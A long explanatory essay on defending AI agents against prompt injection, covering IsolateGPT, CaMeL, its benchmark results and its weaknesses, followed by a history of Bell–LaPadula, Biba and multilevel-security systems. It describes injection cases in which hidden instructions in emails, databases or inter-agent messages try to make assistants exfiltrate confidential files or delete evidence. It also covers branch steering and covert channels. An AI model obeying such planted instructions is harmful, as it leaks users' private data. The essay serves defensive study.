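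In one test, an email contained instructions for the assistant to send a confidential document from the user's online drive to an attacker and then delete the evidence. An otherwise similar system without isolation followed the instructions. In IsolateGPT, the mail app needed the user's permission to contact the drive app, and the attack failed.

Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks from an extended benchmark, using GPT-4. About 20 percent succeeded against the system without isolation. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6 percent led to a permission request, each with a warning that it looked suspicious. An attack could succeed only if the user approved the request despite the warning, so the protection depends on users heeding it. The two systems scored equally on ordinary tasks, and isolation added less than 30 percent to the running time for about three quarters of the queries.

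Wu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within one app. That leaves out Alex's problem, because Priya's figures and Marco's message are both in the mail app. IsolateGPT would ask Alex to approve each outgoing email, but its design does not separate Priya's figures from Marco's message.

### CaMeL: a plan written as code

The two-model pattern has a gap that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich identified in their 2025 paper introducing the system CaMeL. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the steps without reading the notes, and the quarantined model extracts the address. If an attacker has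 planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out the steps as planned but sends the document to the attacker.

The pattern protects the *control flow* (which actions the agent takes and in what order) but not the *data flow* (which values those actions use). CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") is meant to protect both.

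The privileged model first turns the user's request into a complete program in a restricted version of Python. It receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data the tools return. Where untrusted text has to be interpreted, the program calls the quarantined model, often specifying the type of answer it needs, such as an email address. The quarantined model has no tools, and its answer goes into a variable that the privileged model does not read.

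A custom *interpreter*, an ordinary program, then runs the plan step by step and records which values each new value depends on. If the address came from an email, for example, the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too. Each value also carries tags that record its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data and do not themselves grant access to it.

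Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the metadata on the call's arguments against a security policy. The policy in Willison's example always allows the agent to fetch an email but allows it to send one only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, CaMeL can prompt the user. The interpreter therefore acts as a reference monitor, and its checks can use the origin of every argument, which the tool call alone does not include.

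### Alex's inbox under CaMeL

Suppose Alex asks CaMeL to answer the unanswered messages, using the rest of the inbox where it helps. In simplified form, the privileged model might write this plan:

```
messages = get_unanswered_messages()
for m in messages:
    reply = ask_quarantined_model(
        "Answer this message", m, messages)
    send_email(recipient=m.sender, body=reply)
```

Marco's hidden line tells the assistant to attach the latest sales report. The plan has no step that opens or attaches a file, and the quarantined model can't add one, so the instruction has no effect. But the quarantined model can also read Priya's message and could copy the figures into its reply to Marco, with or without an injection.

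The policy check has to prevent this. If the policy requires that recipients be allowed to read everything an email was based on, the interpreter stops the replies to both Marco and Priya, because each reply depends on both messages. It can then ask Alex for approval.

The privileged model could instead plan to give the quarantined model only the message being answered, not the whole inbox. The reply to Marco would then depend only on Marco's message and the reply to Priya only on hers, so CaMeL could send both. An ordinary agent keeps everything in one context, so a system that labels the context as a whole would treat each reply as derived from both messages. CaMeL tracks individual values, so it can track the sources of each reply separately, at least when the plan keeps the messages separate. The drawback is that neither reply can use information from the other message.

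### Fewer attacks succeed, and fewer tasks get done

The version of the CaMeL paper that Willison discussed in April 2025 claims that the system "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Later tests also found that CaMeL improves security, but that it makes agents considerably less useful. *Kairos* (2026) compares CaMeL, with its policies switched on, against an agent with no defence. For one of three agent models, averaged over the four environments, CaMeL reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 28.3 to 0.4 percent, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 87.0 to 40.4 percent.

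*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result from CaMeL's published code, adapted to run on the benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but when it was not under attack, the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for *SecureClaw*'s own system. Both papers present rivals to CaMeL, so there was little reason to tune CaMeL for its best score.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), one of whom also worked on CaMeL, divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent succeeded when every agent used it. The researchers had configured no security policies, so keeping untrusted text out of the planning prevented most of these attacks without any check on the data. No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, so the test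 could not show any benefit for that model, though the researchers warn that attacks adapted to it might still work.

They also measured the loss of usefulness on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models seem to be better at the demanding task of writing a whole program in advance. But even they need to know the format of each tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers added format descriptions to all the tools, as CaMeL's developers had done in their own tests.

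Every attack that still succeeded occurred where one agent passed work to another. In a separate demonstration, a coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and had its quarantined model summarize them. It then sent a notification agent the instruction "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the summary. The notification agent treated the entire message as its user's request, so its privileged model received an instruction planted in the database and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

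All three agents ran CaMeL, and each followed its own plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending instructions and data between agents separately and making the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. After that, no attack in their benchmark succeeded.

### When the data should change the plan

Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's failed tasks to its committing to a plan before seeing the data. CaMeL can take only the steps its program already provides for, whereas an ordinary agent can read a result, notice that it needs another tool and call it. In some AssetOpsBench tasks, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates instead, and the agent that had requested the data carried on without noticing.

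Under CaMeL, the programmer's agent could follow a useful link from one issue to another only if the privileged model's plan had allowed for such links. Alex's assistant would be similarly limited in handling ordinary requests from colleagues. If Priya writes that her questions are in a shared document, the assistant won't open it if its plan covers only reading and answering messages. CaMeL can't make an exception for helpful instructions, because it works by preventing any text in the data from adding steps to the plan.

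This level of protection may not require giving up the ordinary agent loop. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, a system that keeps the loop and uses a programming language's type system to control the flow of data. On AgentDojo, TACIT completed a share of tasks comparable to CaMeL's and blocked every injection except one, which the paper attributes to how the benchmark counts attacks.

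A planner can also write branches for different situations in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A separate model processes the screen and selects a branch, while the planner gets no input from the screen. But this gives the attacker some influence again, through what the paper calls *branch steering*. A fake button on a web page can cause the separate model to select a harmful branch that the planner had included for another situation.

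The same could happen in Alex's inbox. A plan might attach the sales report whenever a message asks for it and the sender belongs to the finance group. If the quarantined model decides who belongs to that group by reading the message, Marco can pass the check by writing that he is a member. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) concludes that a fixed control flow suits tasks with known tools and steps but is not enough for an agent working on changing web pages. The paper's system also restricts in advance what the agent may do within each branch.

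### False data in a valid plan

Even a plan without branches can produce a harmful result from false data. Suppose Alex asks the assistant to enter the date of Marco's next meeting in the calendar, and Marco's message gives the wrong date. The quarantined model extracts that date correctly and the plan calls the calendar once, as intended, but the entry is wrong because CaMeL can establish that the date came from Marco but can't establish that it is true. A policy could require Alex's approval for any calendar entry based on someone else's email, but that would also interrupt every legitimate use.

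The records of where data came from can also have gaps. A plan might set a variable to "yes" if Marco's message contains a certain word and to "no" otherwise. Both values come from the trusted plan, but Marco determines which one the variable gets. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL's interpreter left such a variable marked as trusted. A policy check that relies on that mark could approve an action that Marco had influenced.

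Most of CaMeL's protection for data flow also depends on someone writing suitable policies. The CaMeL paper, as Willison quotes it, acknowledges that users have to specify and maintain these policies. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system in Amazon's cloud service. He doubts that ordinary users should have to think about such policies.

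## What does the Bell–LaPadula model permit and forbid?

The US military's rules for paper documents are an older counterpart to the policies that CaMeL needs. Each document had a classification, each person had a clearance, and people could read only what their clearance covered. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) translated these rules into a mathematical model of a computer. Bell and LaPadula wrote it at MITRE, a research organization, in response to the same Air Force concerns that prompted Anderson's study.

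### Programs that copy what they read

The military could protect paper documents by vetting readers and locking the documents up, because a pencil or a safe can't pass a document on by itself. On a computer shared by users with different clearances, a program can do so if it is a Trojan horse. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) gives the example of a program that displays part of a classified document and secretly saves a copy where the program's author can read it.

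According to *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, the Pentagon's worldwide command and control system turned out to be vulnerable to Trojan horses of this kind, so only people with a Top Secret clearance could use it.

Bell and LaPadula treated each process as a surrogate for its user. They looked for rules that would hold however the process behaved, rather than trying to predict what it would do with the data. They also ruled out approximate answers, so a rule that usually prevented leaks was not enough.

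### Higher, lower or neither

In the model, every subject and every object has a level (r, C), where r is a rank and C is a set of categories. The military ranks run from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. Categories mark subject areas, such as nuclear weapons, and Landwehr notes that a reader needs clearance for every category on a document. One level *dominates* another if it is at least as high in rank and includes all the other's categories:

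(r₁, C₁) dominates (r₂, C₂) exactly when r₁ ≥ r₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

For example, (Secret, {Nuclear}) dominates (Confidential, {Nuclear}). But in some pairs neither level dominates the other, such as (Secret, {Subs}) and (Top Secret, {Planes}) (Bellovin, 2005). Someone with a (Top Secret, {Planes}) clearance may not read a (Secret, {Subs}) file, even though Top Secret outranks Secret.

Any two levels nevertheless have a join, which has the higher of their ranks and the union of their categories. Mathematicians call such a structure a *lattice*, and *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) describes military labels in these terms. The reader lists for Alex's inbox were combined by intersection rather than union, but the effect is similar because each additional category reduces the number of people who may read the result.

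The join of two labels can be too low for the combined information. Landwehr imagines a picture of the Statue of Liberty with the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". The picture and the caption could each be unclassified on their own, but together they might be Top Secret. The join of two unclassified labels is still unclassified, so a person has to notice the problem and raise the label.

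### Reading down and writing up

The model represents a system at any moment by a *state*. The state records which subjects are using which objects and how, what permissions they have, and the level of each subject and object. A state is secure if it satisfies three properties.

The *simple security property*, often shortened to "no read up", requires a subject's clearance to dominate the level of any object it reads. It is the only one of the three in the 1973 definition of security, and it would not stop the program in Landwehr's example. A user with a Secret clearance may run that program on a Secret file, and the property does not prevent the program from copying the contents into an unclassified file. Bell and LaPadula saw part of this problem in 1973, when they warned that a process allowed to add text to a file could add information above the file's classification, which less cleared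 users could then read.

Their later reports address this with the *star property*, also written \*-property and often called "no write down". *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* (Bell, 1988) states that the level of every object a subject is altering must dominate the level of every other object it is viewing. The program may still read the Secret file, but it cannot write to an unclassified one at the same time.

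The *discretionary security property* adds an ordinary permission list, the access matrix. Even when the levels allow an access, the matrix must also contain a permission for it. Priya could therefore withhold a draft from a colleague with the same clearance, but she could not give it to someone whose clearance is too low.

*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) analyses a version of the Bell–LaPadula model in which each subject has a clearance and a current level, and the clearance must dominate the current level. A subject may read objects whose level its current level dominates, and may append to objects whose level dominates its current level. It may both read and alter an object only if the two levels are equal. Subjects have a current level because someone with a high clearance sometimes needs to write at a lower level. For example, a general with a Top Secret clearance can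 write an unclassified memo by working at the unclassified level, but can't open secret files in the meantime.

These rules let a subject append to a file it is not allowed to read. Appending reveals nothing in the file but could badly damage it.

### Two messages with different categories

Suppose Alex's company labels Priya's message (Confidential, {Sales}) and Marco's (Confidential, {Operations}), and gives each sender's mailbox the same level as their message. Alex has clearance for both categories. Sending a reply counts as appending to the recipient's mailbox, so what the assistant may do depends on its current level.

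| Assistant's current level | Messages it may read | People it may write to, besides Alex |
|---|---|---|
| (Confidential, no categories) | Neither | Priya and Marco |
| (Confidential, {Operations}) | Marco's | Marco |
| (Confidential, {Sales}) | Priya's | Priya |
| (Confidential, {Sales, Operations}) | Both | Neither |

To use both messages, the assistant has to work at the level in the last row, where it may write only to people cleared for both categories. The system would refuse even a reply thanking Marco for his message, because it compares levels without considering the text. This blocks harmless thank-you notes, but it also blocks one in which a hostile program has hidden the sales figures, and no one has to detect the hidden figures.

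Bell and LaPadula acknowledged that a system could meet their definition of security and still be useless, because its access rules could prevent users from ever obtaining any information.

### Levels that rise and stay up

Under the *high-water mark* principle, the assistant can start at a low level instead of the highest it might need, and its level rises to the join of everything it has read. The principle is older than the Bell–LaPadula model. *Multilevel Security* traces it to a policy written in 1967–68 for ADEPT-50, a system for IBM mainframes. The order of the assistant's steps would determine which replies Alex's colleagues received. The assistant could begin with no categories, read Marco's message, answer him and only then read Priya's. If it read both messages first, it could not answer either of them.

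In some versions, the labels of files rise too. Suppose someone writing a Confidential report looks up a word in an unclassified dictionary on the same system. The program has both files open and could have copied part of the report into the dictionary, so the system relabels the dictionary Confidential. The dictionary becomes Secret when a colleague uses it for a Secret report, and Top Secret when someone uses it for a Top Secret briefing. Most users can then no longer open it, although nothing classified was ever copied into it. The label of a notes file that Alex's assistant opened in every session would rise in the same way.

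Lowering a process's current level is risky because the process may retain what it read at the higher level. McLean argues that if a process retained nothing from a file after closing it, the star property would be stricter than necessary, since writing down would be harmless whenever no higher file was open. If the process does retain what it read, it can still leak that information after closing the file. McLean thinks the property makes sense only if a process is assumed to retain information until its current level changes.

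An agent's context is this kind of memory. So after the assistant reads Priya's message, the assistant's level can safely fall only when the application discards the history and any notes the assistant based on it.

### Programs that may write down

Organizations regularly need to release information derived from secret sources. *Multilevel Security* gives the example of an intelligence analyst who edits a Top Secret document into a Secret report. The analyst's word processor has to read the document and write the report, which the star property forbids.

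The model deals with this by exempting some programs, called *trusted subjects*, from the star property, though they must still obey the other two properties. Bell recalls that the exemption came from difficulties with MITRE's prototype of a secure Unix system, where the original star property had proved too simple.

The exemption leaves people to decide when enough sensitive content has been removed from a document to justify a lower label, which Landwehr calls the sanitization problem. He assigns the decision to the document's creator and a security officer. The model does not provide a test that a trusted program could apply, or a way to protect the program from attackers, so the program becomes part of the trusted computing base and must be verified separately.

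If Alex's company made the whole assistant a trusted subject, the star property would no longer restrict the component that reads Marco's hidden instructions. It would be safer to trust only a small release program, which the assistant could ask to send Marco one of four fixed replies, such as "Thanks, I have received this". The choice of reply could reveal at most two bits about the figures per message, though the timing could reveal more. The program would be easy to verify, but it could not answer any real question from Marco.

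### The rules upside down

The Bell–LaPadula properties don't prevent an untrustworthy program from corrupting an important file above its level. In 1975 Kenneth Biba proposed a model that reverses the rules to protect integrity. A subject may read only objects whose integrity is at least as high as its own and may write only to objects whose integrity is no higher than its own. *Multilevel Security* gives the example of a heart monitor whose ordinary software may read the calibration data but not change it, so a fault during normal use can't spoil later measurements.

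Suppose Alex's assistant has high integrity and tries to open a web page written by a stranger. Biba's strict rules forbid it from reading the page. A more practical variant, the *low-water mark*, lets the assistant read the page but then lowers its integrity to the page's level. After that, the assistant may not change anything with high integrity, which could include Alex's calendar and the assistant's own settings. A rule like this could have stopped the attack that planted a false memory in ChatGPT, if the memory store had been labeled high-integrity.

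LOMAC, an extension to the Linux operating system, applied this principle. It treated system files as high and the network as low, and it downgraded a program as soon as it received network traffic. An attacker who took over the program and obtained an administrator's command line still could not alter the password file. But the restriction also interfered with system tasks such as logging, which then needed trusted code. Biba's rules therefore require exceptions too.

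Biba's rules do not protect confidentiality. After the assistant has read the hostile page, it may still read Priya's message, because reading upward is safe for integrity. It may also write to the stranger, because the stranger's mailbox has low integrity. The company could prevent this by treating every outgoing email as a high-integrity action, but then the assistant could not reply to any outside message it had read. The star property stops the leak more directly, because it depends on the label on the figures, not on whether the page was trustworthy.

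A system that needs to protect both confidentiality and integrity should keep separate labels for them. If both models used the same labels, a subject could read only at or below its level for confidentiality and only at or above it for integrity. It could therefore read only at its own level, and likewise write only at that level.

### What the theorem proves

Bell and LaPadula's best-known result is the *basic security theorem*. Write a state as (b, M, f), where b is the set of accesses currently in use, M is the access matrix and f assigns the levels. In the first version, each step from (b, M, f) to a new state (b\*, M\*, f\*) must meet two conditions:

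1. The levels stay the same, so f\* = f.
2. Every access in b\* that was not already in b satisfies the security rule.

If the system starts in a secure state, every state it can reach is then secure. The proof is by induction. At each step, the old accesses still satisfy the rule because no level has changed, and the new ones satisfy it by the second condition. The later version covers all three properties and allows levels to change, as long as each step also withdraws any access that the new levels make improper. Designers can therefore check each type of operation once, without examining every possible sequence.

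McLean argues that people read too much into this result, because the same induction works for almost any property of states. One could call a state "secure" if subjects read only files above their clearance. The theorem would hold for any system that starts in such a state and permits only steps that preserve this property, even though every read would be a leak. The theorem therefore gives no reason to believe that the model's definition of a secure state is right. Bell agrees that the theorem does not justify the definition.

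### System Z

McLean then describes a system he calls Z, which starts in a secure state and has one type of operation. Whenever a subject requests access to an object, Z lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, adds the permission to the access matrix and grants the request.

If Alex's company ran System Z, the assistant could ask to send Priya's figures to Marco. The system would remove the Sales category from her message, lower everything else to the same level and send the email. Each state would be secure by the definition, because when every level is the same, nothing counts as reading up or writing down. McLean concludes that an adequate definition of security must restrict how a system moves from one state to the next, as well as the states themselves.

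McLean's own attempt to add such a restriction shows how difficult this is. His version rules out System Z's operation, but still lets a system lower a file's level by itself when nobody is using the file, and someone can then open the file in a separate step. McLean admits that this can obviously lead to breaches.

Bell grants that System Z satisfies the definition but denies that this is a flaw. In his view, a model helps designers analyse certain aspects of a problem and can leave out others, as Newton's account of the planets leaves out nuclear forces. He and LaPadula had defined three aspects of security and said that others existed. A designer who objects to System Z can add a rule of *tranquility*. Under strong tranquility, the levels of objects never change once the system is running. Under weak tranquility, they change only when an authorized subject requests it.

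McLean had anticipated the appeal to tranquility. He objected that the 1976 version of the model did not include this rule, that one of the model's example operations violated it, and that a system whose levels could never change would be too restrictive to use. The 1973 report gives each side some support. Its first theorem keeps all levels fixed, as Bell says, but its second allows a running system to lower the classification of files, which is the kind of change through which System Z leaks. Bell and LaPadula state that lowering classifications causes no security compromise, and this is true by their definition because a lower classification can't make a reader's clearance insufficient.

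Bell also describes a case in which System Z's operation would be useful. Military observers near the front carry a computer that must destroy its secrets if capture is imminent. It overwrites every file and then relabels the empty files as unclassified. A mass downgrade is therefore not always a breach. However, Bell notes that the model represents only the relabelling, not the overwriting. The model therefore can't distinguish this safe machine from an unsafe one that relabels its files without erasing them.

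Bell also argues that McLean showed only that two definitions of security differ, not that either is wrong. This is logically correct, but people were relying on the model for more than a definition. McLean cites the 1983 edition of the Department of Defense's criteria, which stated that the star property was enough to prevent Trojan horses from compromising information. System Z is a counterexample to that claim, regardless of what Bell and LaPadula intended.

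The dispute matters for any agent whose tools can change labels. If Alex's assistant can mark a message as public, Marco's hidden line only has to make the assistant do so before sending the figures, and every later check will succeed. Weak tranquility would not prevent this if Alex had the authority to relabel messages and the assistant logged in as Alex. The company would have to reserve that authority for an account the assistant can't use.

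## Why did multilevel security fail to spread, and where did mandatory access control succeed?

A *multilevel secure* system holds data at several classifications and lets people with different clearances share it safely. The Bell–LaPadula model described what a system like this should prevent, and in the 1970s the US government paid for much of the work of building such systems. One project aimed to rebuild the Multics operating system around a small *security kernel* that would act as Anderson's reference monitor, but it never got full Air Force funding and ended in 1976.

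By the end of the decade the Department of Defense had decided instead to publish criteria, rate commercial products against them and let computer companies build the products. The criteria came out in August 1983 and became known as the Orange Book, after the color of the cover. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, a 2015 history by Lipner, explains what happened next. He worked on the Air Force's requirements in the early 1970s, reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later ran a security program at Microsoft, so he had seen the problem from both the government's side and a vendor's.

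### A ladder for vendors to climb

The Orange Book put unevaluated products in class D and ranked the rest from C1 to A1, with each class adding requirements to those of the class below. The examples in the table come from a 1982 draft and a speech from the same year by Roger Schell, deputy director of the government's new evaluation center. The counts sum Lipner's yearly figures and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

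| Class | Main additions | Example in 1982 | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Owners control access to their files | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | Records of what each user does, and clearing of storage before reuse | Security add-ons for an IBM operating system | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | A modified version of Honeywell's GCOS 3 | 28 |
| B2 | A formal policy model and a search for covert channels | Multics, as used in the Pentagon | 6 |
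| B3 | A reference monitor small enough to analyze and test | The Multics that the abandoned project would have produced | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | Honeywell's SCOMP, a small computer with a security kernel | 4 |

GCOS was placed at B1 although it had met none of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, which shows how modest that class was meant to be. The evaluation center's staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". They expected vendors to get their existing products rated C2, quickly add labels to reach B1, and then start the serious work at B2 and above. They assumed customers would buy the results because mandatory controls were the right way to secure a computer.

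The same confidence shaped the rules for B1. The 1982 draft required labels at B1 but not the star property, Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing data to a lower security level. The final version required both, in the expectation that labels would soon be everywhere and to spare programmers from writing one version of an application for B1 systems and another for the higher classes.

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. Three products had reached B1, and vendors had completed twelve evaluations at C2. Most of the later evaluations at the highest levels were of new versions of SCOMP and of one other system, Secure Xenix. Lipner found no new projects aimed at B2 or higher.

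### What counts as a named object?

Evaluation was slower and more contentious than vendors had expected. The 1982 draft had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on, as an example of C2, but in 1984 it received only C1. According to Lipner, discussion at the time centered on RACF's failure to ensure that new files contained no data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought ensuring this would slow the system too much, but a competing product did so and received C2.

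IBM could have predicted that result from the text. Other disputes arose because the people who wrote the Orange Book had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary that the evaluators and vendors did not. Class C2, for example, required control over "named objects", such as files and programs, and it was unclear whether a communication channel between two running programs counted as one. Evaluators and vendors debated such questions in an online forum that accumulated more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant to security.

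Evaluators also asked for much more design documentation than the Orange Book listed for C2 and B1, because they could not understand the products without it. Vendors hired people to write this documentation, which their own developers had little use for. One company's system included a computer used only for administration, which no untrusted user or program could reach. The evaluators still insisted that the company isolate that computer's security components from its other software.

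All this made evaluation expensive, but vendors paid for it when they had a reason to. In 1987 the government adopted a policy requiring agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the evaluation center promoted it under the slogan "C2 by '92". The number of evaluations completed each year rose from 4 in 1990 to 17 in 1994. So the burden of evaluation alone can't explain why so few companies tried for B2 and above, although those levels required more work.

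### Products without buyers

The last large vendor in the upper classes was Digital Equipment, a computer manufacturer. Its virtual machine monitor for VAX computers would have let operating systems at different security levels share one machine, but Digital cancelled the evaluation in 1990 because it saw too small a market. IBM had built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, in the mid-1980s. It later stopped selling the product and gave it to a security consulting company.

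Lipner writes that by 1990 commercial customers clearly did not need mandatory controls and would not use them. Government agencies, which had the classified data, bought too few systems to change how vendors designed their products. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* adds that multilevel systems rarely gave even their most demanding military and intelligence customers the security they wanted.

Demand for deep security work of any kind was weak in the 1970s. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls the penetration tests that his employer, the System Development Corporation, sold then, before any vendor had offered its clients a multilevel product. Testers broke into clients' computers to persuade them to pay for a thorough redesign. Some clients decided that nobody would really carry out such an attack. Others wanted quick patches, which tended to introduce new flaws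 and make the systems easier to break into the next time. Fixing the underlying problems cost more than any one client could afford, and few customers pressed manufacturers to do it.

Some customers found mandatory controls useful. At an Air Force computing center in the Pentagon, programmers with Secret clearances wrote models that analysts then ran on Top Secret data. The center used a version of Multics with the Bell–LaPadula rules added, and Lipner cites informal reports that the rules worked well there. People doing that kind of work stay at one security level for hours, while somebody answering mail may change level with every message.

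### Email for a military headquarters

Between 1977 and 1979 the US military tested a multilevel email system at its Pacific command headquarters in Hawaii. Long delays in delivering messages had worsened two naval crises in the late 1960s, and the Defense Department wanted to know whether officers would benefit from handling messages on a computer. *Military Message Experiment* (Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff, 1982) reports the results. Officers used a program called SIGMA on 25 terminals to read and file incoming messages, draft replies, circulate them for comment and release the finished text. This is close to what Alex wants from an assistant, except that people did the reading and writing.

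The designers of the SIGMA message system faced a problem that mostly didn't arise in Bell and LaPadula's examples. An officer might read a Secret message and then write an Unclassified reply many times a day. In *Design of a Message Processing System for a Multilevel Secure Environment*, Ames and Oestreicher (1978) considered making users work at one level at a time, but concluded that users would clearly not accept this.

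The designers instead divided the program into up to five processes for each user: one each for Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and a *trusted process*. The first four obeyed the Bell–LaPadula model, so each could read at its own level and below but write only at its own level. The trusted process, like the model's trusted subjects, could move information to a lower level under controlled conditions.

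Each window on the screen had its own level. One set of four lights on the keyboard showed the level of the window the user was typing in, and another beside the screen showed the highest level on display. A user expecting a visitor without a clearance could log in at a lower level, and nothing above that level would appear.

No security kernel existed for the computer that SIGMA ran on, so the designers built the interface as if there were one underneath. SIGMA therefore could not protect real secrets from a hostile program, and the headquarters treated the whole installation as a Top Secret area. The experiment could show what it was like to work under the rules, but not whether an implementation would withstand an attack.

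### Where the star property got in the way

An early design followed the star property strictly and had no trusted process. Under it, an officer replying to a Secret message at a lower level could not use the automatic reply function, because the function copied the addressees, subject and references from the original, and the star property forbade moving even those details to a lower level. Early discussions with users showed that they would not accept this, so the designers relaxed the rule.

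Searching caused a less obvious problem. Suppose an officer searches a Secret file for every message with a certain word in the subject line, and one of the matching messages is Confidential. Because the file is Secret, the search runs at the Secret level and its list of results is Secret too. The officer needs the Confidential process to edit the message, but the Secret process is not allowed to send it the message's number. Under strict enforcement, the officer would have to read the number in one window and type it into another.

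Ames and Oestreicher noticed that this retyping already broke the rule, because the officer was moving information from Secret to Confidential by hand. A malicious program could in principle have chosen which number to display to send a signal, although a person would type slowly and might notice a strange request. They decided to let SIGMA pass the number down itself, in a fixed format and only after the user pressed a function key. In a real system, that key would be connected directly to the kernel. The leak would be no larger than before, and the officer would not have to retype the number.

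Error handling needed a similar exception. Most commands went first to the unclassified process, which passed them to a process at the right level. If an error occurred there, the classified process could not query the unclassified one about what the user had meant, because the query would have been a write down. The trusted process was allowed to pass that query down too, once per key press.

Moving text to a lower level took more effort. The trusted process cleared the screen and showed the text 19 lines at a time, and the user had to confirm all of it. Before a message left the system, the user also had to confirm that its header was unclassified, because the military network treated headers as unclassified. Only certain people could release messages, and only from certain terminals.

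### Keys that users pressed without knowing why

Interviews at the end of the experiment showed that few users understood the security model, the lights or the keys. Most did not find the controls too restrictive, but the confirmations annoyed them because they did not see their purpose. Wilson and colleagues give several reasons. The system started late, and by then the officers with the most security training had moved to other posts. Everyone worked in a Top Secret area and thought about classification less than people who open and close safes all day. They also trusted computers completely, though Wilson and colleagues note that tests of other systems had nearly always shown such trust to be unjustified.

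Only a few users objected to reviewing text before lowering its security level, though this took longer than pressing the function key. Perhaps they saw the point of the review, since an officer reading a paragraph knows what might be secret in it. Pressing the key, by contrast, authorized the transfer of a message number between two processes that the officer did not know existed.

The designers did not rely entirely on users' understanding. Each key press allowed only a small transfer, which limited how much a malicious program could send to a lower level even if an officer pressed the key without thinking. For longer lists of messages, the system asked the user to confirm how many entries it was handling at each level, and an unexpected number could reveal a mistaken request as well as a leak. Such confirmation works partly by limiting the speed of transfers, so it protects less if people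 approve large transfers as automatically as small ones.

Lipner says the experiment demonstrated that a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model was "almost unusable" for multilevel email and hard to use securely. Wilson and colleagues, reporting on the trial itself, call the restrictions "tolerable" and say they did not make the system less useful or convenient. The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because users never worked with the strict model. The designers had rejected it before the trial began, so users worked with a version that had exceptions for replies, searches, errors and downgrading.

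Those exceptions would have been the hardest part of a real system to secure. Wilson and colleagues estimate that a program like SIGMA contains about half a million instructions, too many to verify. With a kernel underneath, most of those instructions would not matter to security, but the trusted process would still matter, because any mistake in it could release classified text.

### Rules about messages instead of files

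Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory drew a different lesson from the experiment. Their security model for a family of military message systems, published in 1984, defined security at the level of the application, while earlier models had dealt with the files and processes of an operating system.

Officers think in terms of drafts, replies and releases, but the operating system's rules treat these as sets of reads and writes, so some harmless actions count as violations. With SIGMA's message file, for example, if the system protects only the file as a whole, taking a Confidential message out of a Secret file counts as a downgrade. If each message in the file has its own label, no downgrade is needed. Labeling each paragraph would save users more work, as Wilson and colleagues point out, but the system would have more labels to track.

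Landwehr and colleagues wrote an informal version of the model so that users could check whether its rules matched their work, and a formal version precise enough for designers to test an implementation against. The paper also introduced access rules based on *roles*, which attach permissions to a job rather than to a particular person. SIGMA had already treated releasing a message as a special privilege, which is natural to assign to a role.

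In Alex's company, a rule at this level might allow only a finance manager to release unpublished figures to someone outside the finance group. Alex and Priya could both read that rule and notice if it was wrong, but most people couldn't do that with a rule about categories and current levels. The 1984 model may have been easier to understand than Bell and LaPadula's, but nobody built a trustworthy implementation of it, so there is no operational record to show whether it worked in practice.

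### Files that only their author could open

Other users had trouble with rising labels a decade earlier. The Pentagon used ADEPT-50, the time-sharing system that introduced the high-water mark, during the Vietnam War. Schaefer wrote the mathematical description of the system's rules and often traveled to Washington to help the military staff who used it.

ADEPT-50 applied the principle to saved files as well. Only people on the access list of every file the author had opened during the session could open the saved file, and after a few files that often left only the author. Users created or changed a file, closed it and found that their colleagues could no longer open it, as with the reply in Alex's inbox that only Alex could read.

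Schaefer remembers users as confused and frustrated, but Landwehr's survey reports that the system gave them an acceptable interface, citing conversations with Schaefer and the system's designer. Schaefer may have changed his mind in the intervening decades, or he and Landwehr may have meant different things by "acceptable". We know about users' reactions to these early systems mostly from the people who built them.

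### A secret in the speed of the machine

Even a system that enforces every rule can leak through a *covert channel*, a path that carries information though it wasn't designed to. Suppose a Trojan horse running at the Secret level is built to send a password to an accomplice program at the Unclassified level. The star property stops it from writing to any unclassified file, but the two programs share a processor and memory. To send a 1, the Trojan horse uses so much memory that the machine has to keep moving data to and from the disk. To send a 0, it does nothing. The accomplice repeatedly times a short calculation, reading a slow run as 1 and a fast run as 0.

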